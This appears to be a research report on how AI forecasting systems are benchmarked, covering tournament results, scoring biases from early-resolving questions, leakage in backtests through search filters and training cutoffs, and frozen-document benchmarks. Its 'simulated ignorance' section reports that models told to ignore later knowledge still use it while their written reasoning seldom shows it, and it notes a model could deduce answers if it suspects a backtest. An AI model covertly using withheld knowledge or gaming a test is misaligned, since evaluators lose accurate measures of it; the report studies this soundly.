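On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, the winning bot was built by Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas and estimates he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot entered by Metaculus finished 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

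The Cup's questions resolved within about four months. They included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for the longest time, which favors a program that can check the news all day.

The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and de Neufville compares its results to exhibition matches. In Metaculus' separate summer comparison, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an insignificant 0.26 points per question. Wilson reports that four of the professionals outscored every bot.

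The claim that people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead comes from the same Hindustan Times article. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), apparently a Croatian version of the article, credits *The Economist*, so the two newspapers count as one source. The article attributes the claim only to Riviere, the Mantic forecaster, and gives no data for it. Riviere has no obvious commercial reason to talk down AI, but the claim is still only an informed opinion.

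Good Judgment argues that AI does best where there are long data series, clear base rates and quick feedback, and that its clients' hardest problems have none of these. ForecastBench's market questions provide some support: in April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3% on them and the best AI system scored 75.8% (higher is better). That was a large lead at the time, and some market questions concern new and unusual situations.

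The gap in Good Judgment's figures is between types of question, not horizons. ForecastBench's dataset questions have horizons of up to ten years, while a market question may resolve in two days. A forecaster can lack data on a short-horizon question and have plenty on a long-horizon one. The figures are therefore better evidence that humans lead on unfamiliar events than that they lead on distant ones.

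In a November 2026 post, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers it unsettled how far AI's success on ordinary questions extends to other kinds, including long-range ones. His preferred experiment would use an AI with no knowledge of recent events.

Alexander also doubts that skill carries over to forecasts of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. The question had a horizon of only a few months, so forecasters can miss sudden changes even over short horizons.

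### Comparing rankings by horizon

No major forecasting benchmark appears to publish a separate ranking for each horizon. ForecastBench collects forecasts at eight horizons, but its main leaderboard reports scores for dataset questions, market questions and the two combined. Only its preliminary leaderboard comes close to ranking models by horizon, because a new model's first ranking there is based on one-week forecasts.

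Researchers could already compare horizons up to a year. By December 2026, the one-year forecasts from every ForecastBench round up to early December 2025 had reached their resolution dates, and the benchmark publishes the forecasts themselves. Researchers could rank the same models on the same series at 7 days and at 365 days and measure how closely the rankings agree.

The correlation between models' short-horizon and long-horizon scores would be only a rough measure of whether skill transfers. With 30 independent models and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.85, and it would be wider in practice because models from the same company make similar errors. Luck would also lower the measured correlation. If it accounted for half of the variation in each set of scores, the correlation would be 0.5 even if skill transferred perfectly. And because one-year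 forecasts from neighboring rounds cover nearly the same year, a single recession or war could affect the whole long-horizon ranking.

The first three-year results are due in July 2027 and will cover models from 2024. Researchers will have to decide whether any relationship between short- and long-horizon skill in those models still holds for the models in use by then.

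## How do scores mislead while many questions are still open?

The questions that resolve first are a biased sample of the questions asked. Like the earlier question about bird flu cases, "Will the company file for bankruptcy by 31 December?" can resolve early only as yes. An evaluator who scores only resolved questions will therefore see too many yeses, and forecasters who give high probabilities will look better than they are.

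### A ranking that reverses on the last day

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions, all with a deadline one year away. Twenty of the events will happen, at times spread evenly over the year. Forecaster A gives each event a 20% chance, which is right on average, and forecaster B gives each 60%. The table shows their average Brier scores (lower is better) on the questions that have resolved.

| Months since the forecasts | Resolved yes | Resolved no | A's score | B's score |
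|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 15 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

After three months, A scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on every resolved question and B scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The other 80 questions all resolve no at the deadline. Over the full set, A then averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and B averages 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.32.

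Collecting more results before the deadline doesn't help. After nine months B has beaten A on all 15 resolved questions, but this record is misleading because a forecaster who answered 100% to everything would have a perfect score at that point.

The problem is harder to notice in a benchmark that keeps adding questions. Suppose the evaluator asked 100 questions a year ago and a similar batch three months ago. Of the 105 questions that have resolved, 25 resolved yes, or 24% instead of 20%. A is now well ahead of B, but a third forecaster who gives every event a 24% chance beats A, scoring 0.181 to A's 0.183.

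Some questions create the opposite bias, toward no. For example, "Will the prime minister still be in office on 31 December?" can settle early only as no. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. They found 798 that could settle early only as yes and 197 only as no, so the bias toward yes should usually dominate. Another 775 concerned events with a fixed date, such as elections, and the remaining 235 were ambiguous or could settle early either way.

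### Early answers on Metaculus

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event looks wrong while questions are still open. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated such a forecaster on 100,000 independent events. Whenever Lehmann collected the results before the last deadline, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The mismatch disappeared once every deadline had passed.

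Lehmann then looked at 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Among questions with the same forecast, including those 35 raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small because Metaculus is old and most of its questions had passed their deadlines. Metaculus corrects for the effect in its public track record.

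The effect is larger among long-range questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected and five before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of resolving. If only those seven are counted, forecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI progress. But the analysis also counts the open questions. Of all 41, forecasters had given four a 25–50% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and one of the four had, which is consistent with their forecasts.

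### Forecasts that aim at early answers

Early settlement can also change what people forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. If a 100-day question settles after ten days, forecasts from those ten days make up a person's whole score on it, instead of a tenth of it. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in the first ten days and can't happen afterward. An honest forecaster says 2%, but a forecast of 17% has the best expected score. Sempere and Lawsen found that the crowd's forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 were broadly consistent with this incentive.

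Hoga and Lehmann show that any strictly proper score has the same flaw if forecasters receive their rewards when a question settles and prefer earlier rewards. Let p be the probability of the event, q the probability that it happens early, and r the extra value a forecaster puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, the most rewarding forecast is

(p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If p and q are both 20% and r is 0.5, the best forecast is 27%. As r grows, the best forecast approaches 100%, which is also the forecast that wins on a leaderboard that counts only early results. A developer who keeps whichever version of a language model leads an early leaderboard will select for the same overstated probabilities, even though the model itself isn't impatient for prizes.

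Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by 202 Metaculus users on fixed-date events and on events that could happen at any time, after adjusting for topic. Where events happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% for fixed-date events and 36.4% for events that could happen at any time. They attribute the difference to impatience, partly because forecasts were too low on questions that asked whether something would not happen. But people who expect too much change would also forecast too high on whether something will happen and too low on whether it won't, so the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

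AI systems make a similar error even without a reward for impatience. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, with deadlines up to 31 December. They noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within about three months almost always resolved no, including questions about deadlines for EU policies and for a labor agreement at Canada Post. Overall, 29.1% of the questions resolved yes, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%.

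Bosse and colleagues waited until mid-January 2026 to resolve the questions, so their scores penalize this tilt toward yes. Scores from November would have rewarded it on questions about institutions, because only the few where the institution had already acted would have resolved by then.

A no can also take longer to confirm after the deadline than a yes. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. A news report could confirm that it had, but a lack of news wouldn't prove that it hadn't. The agents that Bosse and colleagues used to settle questions got this one wrong.

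### Logical leakage in backtests

In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that have already resolved but that it should not know about. If they choose questions because an answer exists, they introduce the same bias. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, because a forecaster can work out the answer from the fact that the question is in the test.

If a question can be settled before its deadline in only one way, including it in a backtest before that deadline gives away the answer. Suppose a time traveler from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. Similarly, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher could score the question in a 2025 backtest only because she had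 died, which means the answer must be no.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues' dataset contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" At least 3.8% of its questions had settled early in this way. The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024.

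These shares are large enough to change rankings. If a model scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and scores perfectly on the other tenth of the set by deducing the answers, its average improves to 0.18. That gain of 0.02 equals the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. A model can only make this deduction if it knows or suspects that it is in a backtest. But a model trained on old resolved questions could learn to associate distant deadlines with yes without reasoning about dates.

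Logical leakage distorts scores even if no model exploits it. Suppose 3.8% of a dataset consists of questions that resolved yes early, and one forecaster gave them 10% while another gave them 60%. These questions give the second forecaster a 0.025 advantage in average score over the whole dataset, even if 10% was the better estimate across all similar questions.

Writing questions from old news causes a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Daily Oracle, the news-based benchmark from Dai and colleagues, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of Daily Oracle's questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any articles.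 It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The model's original training data can't have covered the events, so it must have learned from how the questions were written. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing gives 50%, the same method reached only 55%.

### The mix changes as questions resolve

ForecastBench's dataset questions don't have the early-yes problem, because each one compares a figure on a fixed date with a threshold. But questions with short horizons still resolve first. The table shows the horizons of the resolved dataset forecasts for a model that joins every two-week round, assuming no publication delays.

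| Days since the first round | 7-day | 30-day | 90-day | 180-day | 365-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 365 | 31% | 28% | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| 730 | 24% | 24% | 21% | 19% | 13% |

A model that is good at one-week forecasts and poor at six-month ones will start near the top and slip over the following year, although the model hasn't changed. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment corrects for harder questions, but not for a model being relatively weaker on one kind of question. A shift from 7-day to 30-day questions may have helped push three Google DeepMind entries below the superforecasters in spring 2026.

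Market questions change the mix of scored questions more slowly and less predictably. The backtest in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* took 200 questions of each type from two rounds about five months old. The dataset questions produced 591 outcomes, because their 7-, 30- and 90-day forecasts had come due, while the market questions produced 200. Each type counts for half of the overall score, so half the score came from market questions that had settled within about five months. Market questions on slower-moving subjects, or with later deadlines, could be included only if they settled early.

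The superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 show how long the drift lasts. The first comparison by Karger and colleagues included 422 dataset forecasts with horizons of up to 180 days. The one-year forecasts came due in July 2025, and the next, at three years, come due in July 2027. Until then, the human comparison covers no horizon longer than one year.

ForecastBench partly avoids the gap in market questions by scoring open ones against the crowd's current forecast, which brings its own problems.

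### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to hold back each score until the question's deadline, even if the answer is known earlier. In the example of 100 questions, the evaluator would publish nothing for a year and then rank A first. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best option for most forecasting. They would ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January, rather than when it will invade, and reward nobody before that date.

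The number of questions this rule excludes depends on how many deadlines have passed. Lehmann had to drop only 35 of 2,018 Metaculus questions, or 1.7%. For very long forecasts, the rule leaves nothing to score. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake struck there in 2019. The forecasts as a whole can't be judged until 2038, though the one for that area looks like an underestimate.

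The rule has to depend on the deadline, not on whether a question settled early. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes events on the prediction market Kalshi that settled more than an hour before the listed closing time, because that time would mislead the model. When questions can settle early only as yes, such a filter creates the opposite bias. It would remove nearly all 20 yeses from the example and leave the 80 noes, so a forecaster who always said 0% would score almost perfectly. The effect on the Kalshi results depends on how many of the excluded markets could settle early only as yes.

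For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if the evaluator could know the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be. This excludes the questions about Sudan and the Queen. It also limits the horizon to six months for a model whose knowledge stops six months before the test. The evaluator loses most of the long-range questions, which were already the scarcest.

Evaluators can also compare forecasters only on questions that share a deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, which each day takes 30 Polymarket questions due to resolve the next day. FutureX, another live benchmark, uses questions due within a week. Its rounds differ in subject and difficulty, so *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* mainly compares systems within the same round. FutureX also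 publishes an eight-week ranking of systems that took part in at least three rounds, based on which system beat which.

A shared deadline gives quick results only if it is close. Polymarket-Sim would need 15 days to collect the roughly 440 questions needed to detect a gap of 0.02, even if all of them were independent, and every forecast would be one day ahead. A next-day benchmark also needs events with fixed dates, such as matches, because a "by December" question that is still open on 30 December will almost certainly resolve to no. The 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues allowed longer horizons, but their outcomes all depended on the same last few months of 2025.

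Another remedy comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen. In a medical trial that is still running, researchers don't yet know how long the surviving patients will live. They can give extra weight to patients they have followed for longer, to make up for similar patients they haven't followed long enough.

The two batches of 100 questions show how this could work for forecasts. The evaluator has followed both batches through their first three months, so the ten yeses from those months each get a weight of 1. Only the older batch has been open longer than that, so its 15 later yeses and 80 noes each get a weight of 2. The weighted total is 200 questions, of which 10 + 30 = 40 are yeses. This restores the true yes share of 20%, and A's score returns to 0.16.

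The weighting works only if the evaluator has already followed some questions to their deadlines. A model that has existed for three months has no one-year questions that resolved no, so nothing can stand in for its open ones. The weighting also adds little information here, because the 105 weighted results are about as informative as 103 equally weighted ones, and the older batch alone provides 100. It also assumes that the batches are alike. Lehmann points out that patients in a survival study belong to one population, while forecasting questions can concern completely unrelated events.

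Lehmann prefers to ask for probabilities at many dates from the start. If A and B spread their forecasts evenly over the year, A gives each event a 5% chance of happening within three months and B gives it 15%. After three months the evaluator can score all 100 questions, counting the 95 events that haven't happened yet as "no so far". A scores 0.048 and B 0.058, so A, the better forecaster, is already ahead.

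After three months, the gap in scores is much smaller than it will be at the end of the year. Detecting the early gap with 80% power takes about 150 independent questions, compared with about 30 for the one-year forecasts. The early score also covers only those three months, so it can't show whether a forecaster who is right about the spring is wrong about the autumn.

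## Can events that have already happened replace the wait?

An evaluator can score a model within hours by asking it about events that have already resolved, as long as the model has not read about them. For the newest models, that condition limits the question horizon to a few months. Backtesting therefore saves a lot of time on short-range questions but little on long-range ones.

### How a backtest works

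The evaluator chooses a past forecast date and a question that somebody could have asked on that date and that must have resolved by now, whatever the answer. The model receives documents from before that date, or a search tool that should return nothing newer, and gives a probability as if it were forecasting on that date. The outcome is already on record, so a script can score the forecast immediately.

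*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from October 2025 about whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of the year. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 read that the union had just begun a two-week warning strike and was threatening a longer one, and gave 72%. A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues had built gave 30%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the question resolved no and the Brier scores were 0.52 and 0.09. A live test would have taken more than two months to produce these scores, while agents in this backtest typically needed five or six minutes per question.

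Backtesting removes three of the five waits that make up evaluation lag: the horizon, the wait for publication, and the wait for enough questions to resolve. FutureSearch, where Liptay works, reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a forecast costs about $1 with a frontier model. One run through the 1,907 questions it had at the time cost about $2,000 and took hours, so a team could compare twenty versions of an agent for about $40,000. Every version answers the same questions with the same documents, so the team can compare results question by question, whereas a team using a live benchmark can't rerun last quarter's forecasts with a different prompt.

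### The longest horizon that fits

The evaluator has to set both the forecast date and the resolution date after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the forecast date is earlier, the model's training data includes news from after that date, even if it doesn't include the outcome. The longest possible horizon is therefore the number of days from the cutoff to today.

According to FutureSearch (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has a cutoff of April 2026. By 5 December, the window since 30 April was 219 days long. A 180-day question fits in that window if the evaluator chooses a forecast date between 1 May and 8 June. No one-year question will fit before 1 May 2027.

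To compare several models on the same questions, the evaluator has to start from the latest cutoff among them, which shortens the window further. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026. DeepSeek discloses no cutoff for V4.1-Flash, according to the model list in *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), so the only safe starting point is its release on 10 September. The table shows how many forecast dates each window leaves for questions of different horizons.

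| Models tested | Window opens after | Window on 5 December | Dates for 30-day questions | Dates for 90-day questions | Dates for 180-day questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April (cutoff) | 219 days | 189 | 129 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 31 May (later cutoff) | 188 days | 158 | 98 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting from its release | 3 September | 93 days | 63 | 3 | 0 |
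| All three models | 10 September (DeepSeek release) | 86 days | 56 | 0 | 0 |

The window since a model's cutoff is shortest at release, when people most want a score. GPT-6 Astra's window was 126 days on its release day. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.1's cutoff as September 2024. That model came out on 13 November 2025, so its window on release day was 409 days, long enough for some one-year questions.

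Paleka and colleagues reported in 2025 that knowledge cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and releases were coming faster, so fewer months remained for testing. That leaves fewer questions, noisier scores and only short horizons. Paleka and colleagues add that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating their models' knowledge continuously.

The number of usable questions shrinks faster than the window. Paleka and colleagues found that over half of the questions resolving on Manifold each month from July 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often discard such questions because many are personal ("Will I lift weights today?"), but this also removes sensible ones, especially those that resolve quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 219-day window contains only two non-overlapping 90-day periods, so a single surprise could distort half of the evidence at that horizon.

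### Leaks through search

Most forecasting agents search the web, and in a backtest the search tool has to hide everything from after the forecast date. Researchers have usually relied on search engines' date filters to do this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting roughly 100 pages for each. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

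Later information got past the date filters in several ways. A missile-tracking page from 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An old article had a sidebar with a headline about a 2023 launch. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of US–Iranian conflict from 1951 to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

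El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 93 questions from 2025. With the pages that had the worst leaks, its average Brier score was 0.108. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, almost the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

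Leakage was worse for older forecast dates. About 46% of the Google pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions, because older pages have had more time to change. Long-horizon backtests need old forecast dates, so leakage affects them most.

Tao and colleagues measured the same problem with search services sold to AI developers. They recorded search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results. The table covers 60 questions.

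| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but given away, unfiltered | The same, with date filter | Brier score with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No suitable filter | Not tested |

Gemini scored 0.224 with the Tavily results that Tao and colleagues had recorded before the outcomes. The market price scored 0.176 on a larger set of 144 questions. A developer who trusted Exa's filter would have concluded that Gemini was far more accurate than the market.

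Filters can also remove too much. Only 37% of the documents in Tao and colleagues' collection carried a publication date, so a filter that requires one would discard most of what a forecaster could have read at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing updated articles can inflate a model's score, because the original version of an article might have pointed to the wrong outcome, and a live forecaster would have had to deal with it.

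Search results can leak information even when every page predates the cutoff, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people came to care about later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology was prominent in the results. A search for "jan 6" before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. A model can infer from such results that something about that date will matter, even without a leaked headline. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword ranking or older ranking software instead, but expect much worse search results from either.

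### Cutoffs that understate what a model knows

Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Its usual response was that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They could not prove that the training data included later material, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model might have guessed the date.

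A company's standing instructions to its chatbot can also give the model newer facts. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The only firm limit is the release date, and using it reduces GPT-6 Astra's window in the table above from 219 days to 93.

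A model's stated cutoff can also be later than the point where its useful knowledge ends. FutureSearch checked this for Claude Opus 5 because the model's stated cutoff is May 2026 and the company's third backtest, Bench to the Future 3, has forecast dates in late April and May 2026. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from May, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. The model's recall seemed to fade around March. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions close to the end of its training, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them.

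These checks make it unlikely that Claude Opus 5 had memorized many outcomes, but they cannot rule it out, because a model may give a memorized outcome in response to one prompt but not another. FutureSearch acknowledges that the checks also do not remove the advantage of knowing that spring's news better than a model with an older cutoff. In the previous edition, with questions from October 2025, Liptay and colleagues saw signs that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, was using knowledge of later events.

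### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore everything it had learned after a chosen date, the window would not matter. An evaluator could ask a 2026 model to forecast ten years ahead from 2016. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this approach, which they call simulated ignorance, on nine models.

The researchers used about 470 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2023 and 2025. 201 of them resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, April 2024, so every model could have read the outcomes. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025, so no model could have read them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would score about equally well on both groups.

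All nine models still did clearly better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, closing 33%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes models memorize elections and wars more firmly than company results.

The remaining gap between old and new questions was larger for the three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, than for the other six. Their Brier scores were on average 0.086 better on the old questions, compared with 0.064 for the others. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. All four gaps are more than three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

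The written reasoning rarely showed the problem. An automated check found no information from after the chosen date in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers, and the check agreed with human checkers on 94% of a small sample. A few answers did include later information. For example, when asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

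Li, Wang and colleagues used the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question to check whether the newer questions were harder. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of only 0.011. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24, a gap of 0.13. Half of that gap is about 0.07, which fits what remained after the instruction.

A second test gave the same instruction to two models with different cutoffs. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of the year.

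| Questions | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was ahead by 0.068 on the questions whose outcomes it could have read, and behind by about 0.02 on those it could not, so leaked knowledge probably gave it an advantage closer to 0.09. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models would have got worse at the same time.

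Economists have found the same problem in forecasts of economic data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010, 98.0% of the time between then and its real training cutoff, and 40% of the time after that cutoff.

Hiding names and dates did not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from companies' calls with investors, and GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. They also argue that a worse score after an instruction to forget does not prove that the model forgot, since it may be imitating a less informed forecaster. The same objection applies to retraining a model to forget, which Li, Wang and colleagues did not test.

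Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, offer evaluators a quick check of whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge. They give the model the same economic data and the same instruction, but change the date that the prompt gives as today's. One prompt about US interest rates uses May 2005, and its partner uses a date long after the model's release. A model that obeyed the instruction would give similar forecasts in both cases, but none of the models they tested did.

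### Frozen documents

Another way to prevent search leaks is to save the documents before the outcomes are known. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each question a fixed collection of tens of thousands of web pages. The second edition, which Liptay and colleagues describe, uses 1,417 of the autumn 2025 questions that Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote, with about 15 million documents. The third has 2,386 questions, with forecast dates about half a year later.

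FutureSearch had to build a new edition because freezing the documents does not stop newer models from learning the outcomes in training. Claude Opus 4.7 was already too new for the 2025 questions when Liptay and colleagues published their paper in April 2026. Each edition also covers only one short period, and the second edition's questions run for at most about eleven weeks.

When an agent searches, FutureSearch's software runs a live Google search, keeps only the results for which it has an old copy, and writes new summaries from those copies. Agents therefore read old pages, but today's Google search determines which ones appear and in what order. This is the ranking leak that Paleka and colleagues described.

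Evidence on how closely these replayed scores match live ones is limited. Wildman and colleagues say their results suggest the two are comparable, and FutureSearch later wrote that replayed rankings track live ones. Liptay and colleagues provide a partial check. They scored four models on the 2025 questions twice (lower scores are better), once when the models did their own research in the frozen pages and once when they received summaries of research on the live web.

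| Model | Own research in frozen pages | Summaries of live research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For three of the models, the scores differ by 0.005 or less, so the frozen pages do not seem to make questions much easier or harder. But the top two models change places. Liptay and colleagues think Claude Opus 4.6 found information the summaries lacked, which is plausible because a model with summaries could not search further. The comparison therefore reflects research quality as well as the effect of freezing the web.

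They also see support for the method in the fact that agents using frozen pages beat earlier agents with live access. This evidence is weaker than it appears because some of the agents using frozen pages ran on newer models, and a leak would also improve scores. A cleaner test would run the same agent on the same questions twice, first with live access and then with frozen pages.

FutureSearch's agent has done well in both settings. It leads the third edition, came second of 284 bots in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, and ranked 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench. This is one system, and the company tunes it on the backtest. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark by using it repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the final test.

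The backtest has produced one useful result about horizon. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting with two versions of supporting software, its own and the model developer's. The two tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the developer's version scored 0.154 and FutureSearch's scored between 0.143 and 0.145 (p = 0.03). Testing only at 30 days would have missed the difference. This is one comparison among many, so it needs repeating, and both horizons are short.

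### ForecastGym

ForecastGym, which Tao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, stores the search results themselves, including their ranking. From 14 September, their software searched for information on 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, using four search services every two days and stopping before each event took place. It collected about 131,000 results for roughly $130. Once the outcomes were known, models worked through the stored results in order, revising their forecasts as if the days were passing.

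Of the 150 questions, 23 had horizons of 2–5 days, 85 of 6–9 days and 42 of 10–14 days. On the 144 questions that had settled, the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. Without documents, none of the four beat a constant forecast of 0.5. Changing the search service moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four. A live ranking in which each system uses its own search tool may therefore measure the tool as much as the model.

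Every model did better on the 10–14-day questions than on the 2–5-day ones, Gemini by 0.057. Tao and colleagues scored only 21 questions at the shortest horizons, and they suspect that the mix of questions explains the difference, as it did in the human forecasting records.

ForecastGym makes it easy to test changes to an agent's memory or search, but new models still have to wait for a ranking. Its rules allow a model to be ranked only on questions that opened after the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, after every question in the first batch had settled, so Tao and colleagues left it out of the ranking. Its score of 0.208 was better than those of the four ranked models. It scored 0.266 without documents, so there was no sign that it had learned the outcomes in training. The rule is probably stricter than necessary for models with a training cutoff several months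 before a batch. Tao and colleagues did not publish live forecasts by the same models, so we can't tell from their results how closely replayed scores match live ones.

Longer horizons would bring the wait back, because recording a one-year question takes a year. If a model were released on the day the recording ended, with a training cutoff 126 days before release, as with GPT-6 Astra, its training data would cover the first 239 days of the record.

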